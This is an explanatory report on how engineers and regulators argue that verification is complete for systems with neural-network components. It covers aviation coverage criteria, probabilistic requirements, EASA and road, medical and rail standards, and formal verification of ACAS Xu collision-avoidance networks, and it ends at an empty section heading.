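# Arguing that verification is complete for systems with machine-learned components

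## What a claim of complete verification says

Verification is checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Makers of aircraft, trains, cars and medical devices must do this and then convince an assessor, usually a regulator or an independent body, that they checked everything that needed checking. This is a completeness claim, meaning a claim that the engineers have identified and discharged every verification obligation.

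For more than thirty years, aviation has had a workable way to claim that verification of ordinary software is complete. It relies on people writing down what the software must do before anyone programs it. Many newer systems also contain a learned component, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out from requirements. This is usually a neural network, a long formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program tunes the weights until the formula's outputs match a set of labelled examples. Conventional software feeds the network inputs and acts on its outputs.

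A requirement states what the system must do, precisely enough to check. An example is "Set the output to true when altitude exceeds 2,500." Checking whether 2,500 is the right altitude is part of validation, a separate activity. Requirements apply only under stated conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions in which a system or its learned component should work. For a landing camera, the ODD might include daylight, light rain and paved runways, but exclude snow.

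An assurance case brings this material together for the assessor. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), divides such a case into claims, arguments, evidence, context and assumptions. An assumption is a statement on which the case relies without arguing for it. In the study's example, an argument that engineers have eliminated all identified hazards may depend on the assumption that they identified all credible hazards.

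### How conventional software earns the word

The American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE publish DO-178C, the guidance that regulators in both regions accept for approving aircraft software. It sorts software into levels by the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft, from level A, where the effect could be catastrophic, to level E, for which it sets no objectives.

Developers start from system requirements, which come from a separate process that assesses the safety of the aircraft. They refine these into software requirements, at the more critical levels refine those again into detailed low-level requirements, and then write code, recording at each step which item came from which. Testers write their tests from the requirements, never from the code. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain why in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*,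 written for DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard. A tester who starts from the code tends to take its output as the right answer and has no way to notice a requirement that the programmer forgot.

Once every requirement has adequate tests, the engineers measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that those tests exercised. In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway explains that the coverage required rises with the level: none at level D, every statement executed at level C, every decision taken both ways at level B, and a stricter criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at level A. He emphasizes that measuring coverage is a check on whether the requirements-based tests were thorough, not a form of testing.

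The useful moment comes when the figure falls short of 100%. NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, lists four possible explanations for code that no test reached:

- The code does something essential that no requirement mentions.
- A requirement exists, but nobody wrote a test for it.
- The code is dead or extraneous and serves no requirement.
- The code is there for some other configuration of the system.

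All four turned up, or near enough, on a real project. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2*, tested about 6,000 lines of attitude-control code for a scientific satellite, first from its specification and then with extra tests to reach MC/DC. Coverage analysis turned up checks on voltage and on clock rollover that the specification did not contain, and a torque-limiting function that nothing ever called. It also led to error-handling code that the earlier tests had skipped, and one of the new tests there crashed the program. The most instructive find concerned the solar paddles. Programmers had changed the variable recording their deployment from one bit to four, but one line still compared it with 1, so the software used the wrong inertia matrix whenever all the paddles were out. The two matrices were similar enough that no functional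 test had shown a visible difference. What gave the fault away was a branch that never ran. (This is one satellite, as Dupuy and Leveson stress, and the coverage work took about 40% of the testing time.)

"Complete" has a fairly definite meaning here, based on two finite lists, the requirements and the elements of the code. Every requirement traces to tests and code, every piece of code traces back to a requirement, and a gap in either list shows up as a mismatch with the other. This falls well short of proving that the software is correct. NASA cautions that executing code does not mean testing it in every situation, and the method takes the system requirements as given.

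### MC/DC on a decision with three conditions

A condition is a true-or-false expression with no "and" or "or" inside it, and a decision is the larger expression built from conditions. To achieve MC/DC, testers must show that each condition can independently change the outcome of its decision. For n conditions, this generally takes at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report aircraft code with more than 36 conditions in one expression. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while the minimum for MC/DC is 37 tests.

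They also give an example of a fault that passing tests conceal. The program must compute *A and (B xor C)*, where "xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The programmer types B instead of A. The table shows the four original tests and a later one.

| Test | A | B | C | Required: A and (B xor C) | Miscoded: B and (B xor C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | true | false | false |
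| 2 | true | false | false | false | false |
| 3 | true | true | false | true | true |
| 4 | true | true | true | false | false |
| Added | true | false | true | **true** | **false** |

Tests 1 to 4 achieve MC/DC on correct code. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in B and have different outcomes, so B affects the outcome. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for C. Tests 1 and 3 show it for A, because the bracketed expression is true in both and the outcome changes when A does.

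The miscoded version also passes all four tests. The analyst then tries to show that the B inside the bracket has an effect of its own. This requires a test in which the inner B is false while the outer B is true, and no such test can exist because they are the same variable. In tests 1 and 2, where B is false, the outer B makes the result false whatever the bracket evaluates to. Coverage therefore stays below 100% even though every test passes. The engineer goes back to the requirement to write the missing case, with B false and C true, and sees that A must be true for the bracket to affect the result. In that case the requirement gives true, but the code returns false.

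Much of this depends on having the requirement. Measuring coverage showed where the gap was, but the correct result for the new test could come only from the requirement's written expression.

### Where learning breaks the chain

A network might take an image from an aircraft's nose camera and report whether a runway is in view. Its top-level requirement is easy to write. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), a study by aircraft manufacturers with the FAA and NASA, places the difficulty at the next level down, because existing assurance needs explicitly specified behaviour that engineers can trace to the source code, and learned functions do not have it.

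The next step under DO-178C would be to refine "runway in view" into requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. Nobody knows how to do this for the pixels of a runway, which is why the team uses a network and collects labelled images instead. As Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) write in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, the data "encodes the lower level requirements". But a data set is a very partial specification. The altitude requirement specifies the right output for every altitude, whereas ten thousand labelled images specify it only for those images, and many different functions agree on all of them while disagreeing elsewhere.

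Redman and colleagues retell the story of a military network that was trained to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones, scored well on its test set and failed in the field. The enemy tanks had been photographed on overcast days and the friendly ones on sunny days, so the network had learned to detect the weather. (Their source has "urban legend" in its title, so the story is better taken as a parable.) The test set could not expose the mistake because it had the same correlation between tank type and weather as the training set.

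Training adjusts all of a network's weights together to reduce the average error over the examples. No individual weight can be traced to a requirement, and changing one may slightly shift the output on a vast number of images. An assessor of conventional software treats code that can't be traced to a requirement as a problem to resolve, and applying that rule to a network would mean flagging every weight.

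Structural coverage is more misleading, because it gives a perfect score. The program that runs a typical network performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on any image, even a blank one, so a single test case can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

Two tests, at altitudes of 25 and 32,000, satisfy MC/DC for the altitude rule, "altitude exceeds 2,500", but they would also pass if the programmer had typed 3,000. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore recommend testing at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501. These three tests can represent the whole range because the requirement specifies where the behaviour changes and the code treats all altitudes on the same side of that point alike. A network also has boundaries, but they lie in a space with one dimension per pixel, and nobody has specified where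 they should be. Researchers have tried to recover some of the tests' ability to detect errors with neuron coverage, which counts activated neurons instead of executed branches.

Part of the old chain still applies. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, "this program computes this formula" is an ordinary software requirement that engineers can trace, test and measure coverage against. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the draft aviation standard for machine learning leaves the existing software standards unchanged for this stage. A developer could truthfully report complete requirement tracing and complete structural coverage for the program that runs the network without having established anything about runways. An assessor who reads "complete" in such a file should ask what it refers to.

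### Four things that may be incomplete

For the runway detector, it helps to separate four things that people tend to conflate when they call verification "complete": the requirements, the range of conditions examined, the evidence for each claim, and the list of reasons for doubt.

The *requirements* may be incomplete. Suppose nobody stated what the detector should report for a closed runway with large crosses painted on it. Testing against the stated requirements will not reveal the omission. Conventional software has the same weakness, and DO-178C deals with it by delegation. According to Holloway, the implied reasoning is that if the requirements include everything necessary for safety, then software that meets them is safe. Correctness can stand in for safety only on that condition. Holloway and Graydon examined the objectives for high-level and low-level software requirements and found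 none that directly requires showing that those requirements are complete. Conventional projects sometimes find omissions by accident, as the satellite team did when unexplained code led them to features missing from the specification, but a network has no unexplained branches that could reveal omissions in this way.

The *range of conditions examined* may fall short of the ODD even when every requirement is in place. The team may have tested at night and in rain, but never in rain at night. Or the ODD itself may have no entry for low sun on wet tarmac, so a table of tested conditions can be full and still omit it. Agogino and colleagues consider it infeasible to sample a potentially infinite input space completely, so any claim to have covered the conditions depends on how they were divided up.

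The *evidence for each claim* can also be inadequate. "The detector works at night" may be the right claim about the right condition but rest on forty images from one airport. On a checklist, this looks the same as four hundred thousand images from two hundred airports.

The last item is the *list of reasons for doubt*. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. For example, one contractor may have labelled both the training and the test images, so that both contain the same mistakes, or the simulator may render runway lights too brightly. The team can answer every defeater on its list and still have missed some, like the engineers who eliminated every hazard they had identified. Writing the argument out helps because reviewers can then challenge it. According to SRI, a Californian research institute, guidelines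 essentially specify the evidence to produce, whereas an assurance case adds an explicit argument.

These four do not all require the same kind of work. If the list of conditions and the standard of evidence are fixed, a team can count what it has done and what remains. It cannot measure its progress this way when looking for missing requirements or doubts, because somebody has to think of each one and the total is unknown.

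### From "for every input" to a probability

The altitude requirement applies to every input without exception, so a single wrong output refutes it. A requirement of that form on the runway detector would fail at once, because some image somewhere will fool it. Developers therefore rewrite it. In place of

*for every input x in the ODD, the output f(x) is acceptable*

they write something like

*for an input x drawn from the distribution D, the output f(x) is acceptable with probability at least p, and the tests establish this with confidence 1 − δ.*

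Each symbol adds a requirement that the old form did not have. Someone must define "acceptable", for instance as a position error below some tolerance, and justify the value of p from the harm that errors could do. Justifying p is difficult because, as Agogino and colleagues point out, the performance measures developers normally use do not readily relate to safety objectives.

The confidence figure, which is easy to confuse with p, describes the testing rather than the network. If the true probability were below p, a test procedure with confidence 1 − δ would wrongly pass the network at most a fraction δ of the time. A detector can be right on 99.9% of images even when the tests provide only weak evidence for that figure, and tests can also provide very strong evidence that a detector is mediocre.

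The distribution D should be the operational profile, meaning the probabilities with which inputs occur in use, because accuracy can depend heavily on it. Suppose the detector errs on one in ten foggy images and on no others. If 1% of images are foggy, it is right 99.9% of the time. At an airport where 20% are foggy, the same network is right 98% of the time and makes twenty times as many errors. The 99.9% figure also doesn't show that a pilot in fog faces an error rate of one in ten.

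Nobody knows D exactly. Agogino and colleagues explain that developers use the test data as a surrogate for it, and they ask that the test data be independent of the training data and follow the same distribution. Meeting that condition allows a fair test of what the network learned from its data, but does not by itself show that either set represents what the system will encounter in operation. If all the images come from the same ten airports, the two sets can have the same distribution and still not represent an eleventh airport.

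Regulators have begun to write in these terms. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's definition of "learning assurance", which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, the learned component meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance". The FAA's list of characteristics for a trained model includes its expected error.

The new form also changes what a failed test means. If a requirement must hold "for every input", any failure is a defect, and verification cannot finish until someone fixes it. If it must hold only "with probability at least p", a few failures may be allowed, so the team can meet the requirement while knowing of specific images that the detector gets wrong. The team can then no longer decide from the test results alone whether verification is complete. Somebody has to judge whether those particular errors are tolerable, and the requirement does not specify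 which errors are.

All this talk of probability can suggest that the network behaves like a die. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the outputs of learned systems "probabilistic" and in the very next sentence "neither random nor unpredictable", and both descriptions are defensible once it is clear where the chance comes in. A typical network with fixed weights is deterministic: the same image gives the same answer every time. There is some definite set of images on which it is wrong. The engineers do not know which images those are or what share of operation they make up, and the chance lies in whether the next image belongs to that set. (Some systems do pick their outputs partly at random, and for those there is a second source of chance to account for.)

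Statistics can estimate how often a program will receive inputs that make it fail, provided that the test inputs arrive the way the real ones will. Hayhurst and colleagues wrote in 2001 that the usual statistical approaches to quality, which work well for physical devices, do not apply to software. They had a point, because a bearing wears out at a more or less random time, while a program repeats the same mistake whenever it gets the same input. But for a learned component, there is often little other evidence.

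Running one image through the network a thousand times counts as one test. A thousand consecutive frames from a single foggy approach add little more, because the frames are nearly identical and the detector may well miss the runway in all of them. A second copy of the network on a separate computer protects against a broken processor but not against fog, because both copies make the same error on the same image.

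## What regulators and standards accept as complete

Aviation does not yet have a settled standard for learned components that an assessor could apply to the runway detector. Several documents come close, but they differ in how binding they are. A law binds the manufacturer, while a draft has no binding force. A published standard records what a committee of engineers agreed on, and it becomes compulsory only when a regulator or a contract adopts it. At the end of 2026, aviation has the most explicit wording about complete verification, but nearly all of it is provisional. Road vehicles are covered by binding law that rests on a different idea of what is enough.

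### Aviation: checking the checking

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) states the objective explicitly in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper sets out what EASA expects to ask of applicants for approval of a learned component. EASA says the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", but the agency can apply parts of it to a particular project. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already done so with applications from several manufacturers.

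One step in the paper has the odd name "verification of verification". The first verification tests the network, and the second checks that this testing was adequate. DO-178C has the same step for ordinary software, and structural coverage belongs to it. EASA divides the step among three objectives:

- **DM-08** concerns the data. The applicant confirms that the ODD and the data sets are appropriate, which includes checking that the test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".
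- **LM-16** concerns the trained model. The applicant confirms that the activities for verifying it "are complete".
- **IMP-12** calls for the same confirmation after engineers have converted the model to run on aircraft hardware and joined it to the data processing around it.

For LM-16, the applicant has to verify five things:

1. The test procedures based on the requirements are correct.
2. Their results are correct, and the team has justified any discrepancies.
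3. Verification covers all the requirements placed on the learned component.
4. The evaluation of the model's performance covers all pairs of ODD parameters.
5. The checks on the model's stability, meaning its response to small disturbances such as sensor noise, cover the whole ODD.

The first three come almost unchanged from DO-178C. The other two roughly take the place of structural coverage. IMP-12 repeats the first four for the integrated component, and a separate objective covers that component's stability.

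The fourth check covers pairs of conditions because conditions interact. A team that tested at night and in rain, but never in rain at night, fails it. A team could pass without testing worn runway markings in rain at night, as long as each pair of those three conditions appeared somewhere in the test data.

That is about as precise as the text gets, because EASA fixes no measure or threshold for completeness. Visibility is a continuous quantity, for example, so the number of combinations to cover depends on how many bands the team cuts it into. EASA also gives no number of images per pair and no score that the detector must reach within each one. Its advice on a related objective explains some of this reticence. To judge whether a data set is complete, a team needs reliable information about how often things occur across the ODD, and that is hard to get. The agency concludes that the assessment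 has to proceed case by case, with several methods and, usually, extensive expert judgement. It describes some ways of measuring ODD coverage without requiring any of them. (A separate objective, LM-04, calls for numerical bounds on how much worse the model may do on unseen data.)

An applicant and the agency could agree on thresholds for each project. Under DO-178C, the code also provides a second, independent list to check the tests against, and that is harder to replace. The runway detector team writes the ODD and then measures its own test data against it, so the comparison will not reveal a condition that the ODD omits. In DM-08, EASA tells applicants to check the input space and reassess the ODD, but it does not explain how to find what is missing.

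Verification can also stop being complete when the system or its use changes. If the detector fails its final test and the team retrains it, EASA warns that the old test set may no longer be valid and the team may need a new, independent one. An airline may also want to use an approved function at another airport. EASA's table of which objectives apply again after such changes includes DM-08 every time but omits LM-16 and IMP-12. This looks like a drafting error, because the team must still repeat most of the tests that those two objectives check.

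### What the newer aviation drafts change

In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The new issue mainly widens the scope, adding reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic) and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. In a conference paper that September, EASA (2026) still called the issue proposed, so the 2024 text remained the latest final version.

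The rule about pairs will be harder to apply to reinforcement learning. The runway detector's labels don't affect which images it receives. A component trained by reinforcement learning usually acts on its surroundings, and its actions help determine which situations it encounters next, so a table of outside conditions covers less of what it will encounter.

A second draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, is closer to becoming law. In it, EASA proposes detailed specifications that respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The agency planned a second notice for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA's terms of reference list these rules, which include regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers and aerodromes, and all the related certification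 specifications. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving toward domain-specific requirements.

The notice does more to add limits and monitoring than to clarify what "complete" means. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it would at first cap how critical an AI system's function may be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Developers would have to ensure that their test data accurately represent the conditions of use. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them in service.

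The industry standard that might have settled the details is late. EUROCAE will publish it in Europe as ED-324, and SAE International will publish it in the United States as ARP6983. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for a meeting with the FAA, shows that the joint committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more comments in August 2025. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which covers the European half of the committee, still lists the standard as "Draft", with a target date of 31 December 2026 and supporting reports due in mid-2027.

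On one slide, SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". A few lines later they call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Both statements can be true only if "correct" means meeting an agreed error rate, in which case much of the safety argument depends on the rate chosen.

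The draft gives guidance only up to level C, the middle of the five severity levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA will not initially accept learned components at those levels. So a learned component cannot currently get European approval for a function whose failure could be catastrophic, however much test coverage it has.

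The FAA works from individual projects instead. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and agreed with the FAA on the evidence it would need. The case was deliberately easy because the function is at level D, the pilot makes the decision, and the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm. Testers can use that algorithm to get the expected answer for any test input, but they have no equivalent source for photographs of runways.

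Bezzecchi and colleagues also report a disagreement about what completeness should describe. The FAA wants evidence about measurable characteristics of the trained model, including "data completeness", which means that the data cover the domain of valid inputs. It is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over the network that will fly. The same concern applies to LM-16. An applicant who meets it has confirmed that certain activities are complete, including measuring performance, but not necessarily that the measured performance is good enough.

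### Road vehicles: an argument about what remains

Carmakers' older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a failed sensor or a programming fault. But a camera system can also miss a pedestrian with nothing broken, because its training did not prepare it for the scene. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers shortcomings of this kind. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

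| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the team knows the scenario and the vehicle copes | Area 2: the team knows that the scenario can lead to harm |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has considered it, but the vehicle would cope | Area 3: nobody has considered it, and it can lead to harm |

Engineers reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or narrowing the ODD. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios with long test drives, randomised simulation and similar methods. Once they find one they can deal with it, but they cannot count the ones that are left.

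Release therefore depends on an argument about residual risk, the risk that remains after the planned work. The manufacturer first sets an acceptance criterion, such as causing no more injuries per hour than careful human drivers, and then derives a validation target from it, such as a number of test hours without a particular kind of event. At release, reviewers judge whether the evidence makes the remaining risk acceptable, including the risk from scenarios that nobody has found, and whether the manufacturer is ready to monitor its vehicles in use. The closest equivalent to "complete" is having searched long enough to meet the target, so a lax acceptance criterion ends the search early by making the target easy to meet.

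ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to the learned component itself. Developers derive the component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, set requirements for its data, and build an assurance argument from the results. A PAS, or publicly available specification, lets ISO publish quickly, with less consensus than a full standard needs. ISO 22440, on functional safety and AI systems, was a draft in June 2026, according to workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

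UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, relies most on argument. The developer writes a safety case, and an independent assessor examines it. The standard sets no pass mark for driving performance and does not prescribe a particular set of tests. It has long lists of topics that the safety case must address, such as hazards, road users and ways a sensor can give misleading data, but for many of these the developer may explain why the topic does not apply. The lists remind people of hazards they might otherwise forget, but can't help with hazards that the standard's writers also missed.

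European law combines fixed requirements with arguments from the manufacturer. Under Regulation 2022/1426, in force since 2022, manufacturers of automated driving systems must cover a minimum set of traffic scenarios, submit their safety concept to an audit, have their systems tested, and report on their vehicles in service. The regulation gives an indicative criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), but a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre provides technical guidance on describing the operational design domain (ODD) and generating scenarios to cover it.

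The 2026 UN regulation on automated driving similarly requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system, which the authority audits, and a safety case, which the authority assesses and compares with the results of track and road tests. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report what it finds. The regulation has legal effect only in countries that apply it.

### Medical devices and trains

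In its 2002 general guidance on software validation, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conceded that developers cannot test forever and that it is hard to know how much evidence is enough. It treated validation as a matter of reaching sufficient confidence, and it has kept that approach for learned components. In its January 2025 draft guidance for device software that uses AI, the FDA recommends that developers test on data independent of the development data, report the uncertainty in their results, and give separate results for relevant groups of patients, because a good average can hide poor performance in one group. The FDA weighs the results against the device's intended use and the harm an error could do, rather than against a general accuracy threshold. It also suggests that developers plan how to monitor performance after release.

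The FDA can also authorise changes to a model before the manufacturer makes them. In a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer describes the planned changes, the tests that each new version must pass, and the likely effects on benefit and risk. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA and the manufacturer have then agreed how much testing is enough for a model that does not exist yet. The manufacturer is therefore not tempted to choose the criteria after seeing the results, but it has to foresee how a retrained model might go wrong.

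Railways have no comparable rule for learned components. Under the EU's common safety method, Regulation 402/2013, a company that makes a significant change identifies the hazards and shows that it controls each one, and an independent body assesses the work. The company can follow an accepted code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. Few codes or similar systems exist for a neural network that looks for obstacles on the track, so its developers will probably have to estimate the risk. Where a technical failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the design target is at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, or one in a billion hours, which is far longer than any test programme for a camera will run.

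### Lists of items or arguments about risk

The table compares the main documents by their standing in late 2026 and by what a developer has to show before release.

| Document | Standing | Basis for acceptance before release |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (road) | Binding law | Listed scenarios, audit of the safety concept, tests |
| 2026 UN regulation (road) | Binding in countries that apply it | Audited management system, safety case, tests |
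| EU Regulation 402/2013 (rail) | Binding law | Control of every identified hazard |
| ISO 21448 and UL 4600 (road) | Published standards | Argument that residual risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (road) | Published specification | Assurance argument for the learned component |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Provisional guidance | Listed verification and coverage activities |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled software | Recommendations, issued as a draft in 2025 | Performance on independent data, weighed against possible harm |
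| Notice 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 (aviation) | Drafts | Learning assurance, with limits on use and monitoring |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 (aviation) | Draft standard | Listed objectives, up to level C |

The case for a list is that different people can check it and get the same answer. Anyone can check whether the test data contain rain at night, and a company gains no advantage from having a talented safety writer. EASA's version gives up part of this benefit by leaving the thresholds open, so two assessors could look at forty night-time images of rain and disagree about whether that combination is covered. A list also makes people check things they had no reason to suspect, which is how the satellite team found the fault in its solar-paddle code.

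Arguments about residual risk are better suited to requirements that allow some errors. In a safety case, the developer can decide which of the runway detector's errors are tolerable, which a table of covered pairs has no place for. The developer can also admit that hazardous scenarios remain undiscovered. Monitoring after release may reveal them, as well as changes to roads or airports. But the manufacturer often chooses the criterion, gathers the evidence and writes the argument, so the reliability of the safety case depends heavily on an assessor who is able and willing to find its flaws.

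*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) makes a more fundamental criticism of Regulation 2022/1426. Type approval is meant to settle whether a vehicle design is acceptable before the manufacturer sells it. Eriksson identifies three ways in which the regulation copes with systems that nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory: it confines them to an ODD, it judges the whole system's behaviour in scenarios instead of its components' mechanisms, and it relies on road testing and surveillance after sale. The last of these removes the boundary between testing and deployment. In Eriksson's account, approval never resolves the uncertainty, and members of the public become subjects in an experiment that continues after the vehicles go on sale.

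A defender of the regulation could answer that approval has never removed all uncertainty, since authorities recalled cars and grounded aircraft long before either contained a neural network. And if manufacturers had to wait until no unknown hazardous scenarios remained, they would wait forever, because nobody could tell when that had happened. This seems right, but a recall corrects a product that the authority believed had passed. Under the newer rules, the authority knows when it approves a system that part of the evidence will come from the road, with the help of pedestrians who have not agreed to supply it.

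How serious this is depends on whether monitoring can catch a weakness before it hurts someone. If the runway detector only advises a pilot, its misses can be logged while the pilot lands without its help. For a driverless car at speed, a collision may be the first record of an unknown hazardous scenario. UL 4600 partly addresses this by asking developers to tie indicators measured in service to specific claims in the safety case, so that a bad reading shows which claim has failed. Near misses can supply some of those readings if the system or someone watching it notices them.

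The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to accepting monitoring in place of understanding. In Halldale, it argues that aviation should certify AI to the same standards as any other system, and that "black box" systems whose decision-making nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Applied strictly, this would exclude most networks that process images. EASA is trying to allow some of them by limiting the harm they can do. In its September 2026 list of questions for other aviation authorities, EASA suggests asking both whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions and how the operator will detect degraded performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

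## Formal proof and exhaustive checking

The runway detector cannot meet a requirement that must hold "for every input", but networks with a few measured inputs, such as distances and speeds, sometimes can. A mathematical proof can cover the infinitely many inputs in a region. If engineers reduce the inputs to a finite list, a computer can instead try every one. Researchers have used both approaches on ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

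### How a network verifier works

An engineer gives a solver a trained network and a property of the form "no input in region X produces an output in set Y". For a collision-avoidance network, X could be every state in which another aircraft is close and directly ahead, and Y the outputs that mean "no conflict". The solver searches for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the network on it. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time before doing either.

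Most of a network's arithmetic is multiplication and addition, which standard methods for linear inequalities handle well. The difficulty is the function that each node applies to its result, most often the ReLU, max(0, z). A ReLU has two phases. It is active when z is positive and outputs z, and inactive when z is negative and outputs zero. Once the solver fixes the phase of every ReLU, the network becomes linear. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, and for 300 ReLUs that number has 91 digits. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

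Solvers avoid most of the combinations by computing bounds. Take a tiny network, adapted from an example by Katz and colleagues, that computes

*y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)*

for x between −1 and 1. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so simple bounding gives y ≤ 2, which settles nothing. The bound is loose because it allows both terms to be 1 at once. The solver therefore splits on the phase of the first ReLU:

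- If x ≥ 0, the second term is zero, so y = x ≤ 1.
- If x ≤ 0, the first term is zero, so y = −x ≤ 1.

The property holds in both cases, which proves it. On a real network, a solver bounds the outputs, splits into cases when the bounds are too loose, and bounds again. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, delays splitting by temporarily letting a ReLU's output not match its input. It then repairs the mismatch, and splits only after repairing the same ReLU five times. After it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds often determined the phases of all the others.

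A solver is *sound* if its answers are always right, so any property it reports as proved does hold. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always settles the property it is working on. An incomplete solver may return "unknown", as a solver that only computed bounds would have done with the tiny network. Completeness in this sense applies to one property at a time, so a complete solver can settle every property in a file even if the file omits an important one.

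### ACAS Xu and its ten properties

ACAS Xu was designed around a large lookup table. For each situation, the table scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The table takes more than 2 GB, a lot for a certified aircraft computer, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate it, which together take less than 3 MB. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLUs, takes five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and scores every advisory, with the lowest score being the best.

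Earlier work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks because their inputs are continuous, so a fault could lie between the simulated states. They wrote ten properties and used Reluplex to check whether the networks satisfied them.

| Property | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
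| 2 | Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | Proved on 1 network, violated on 35 |
| 3 and 4 | Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 networks each |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved on 1 network |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated on 1 network |
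| 6, 9 and 10 | Consistent advisories in other regions | Proved on 1 network each |

The proof of property 6 took about 50 hours. The counterexamples are at least as informative as the proofs. Property 2 failed on 35 networks because they have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The engineers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the requirement. Checking property 8 exposed a real disagreement between a network and the table, which simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

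By 2026, checking these ten properties was routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest in which the organisers run every team's solver on hardware of equal cost. The ACAS Xu benchmark applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 cases. Three solvers settled every case within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47.

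The same contest included a new benchmark of 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks. Monotonicity usually means that as an input rises, an output moves in only one direction. Four solvers found counterexamples to all 50. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the benchmark, so it is unclear whether a collision-avoidance network should be monotonic in those inputs, and the violations may be as harmless as those of property 2. But none of the ten original properties was about monotonicity, so nine years of work on them could not have revealed these violations.

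*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a slide presentation from Collins Aerospace, begins a list of assurance challenges with "Are requirements complete?" One of its examples is a Boeing collision-avoidance network that engineers analysed with the solver Marabou. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. If they had checked only the first property, their file would have contained a valid proof of that property but not the second finding.

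### Checking every point against a table

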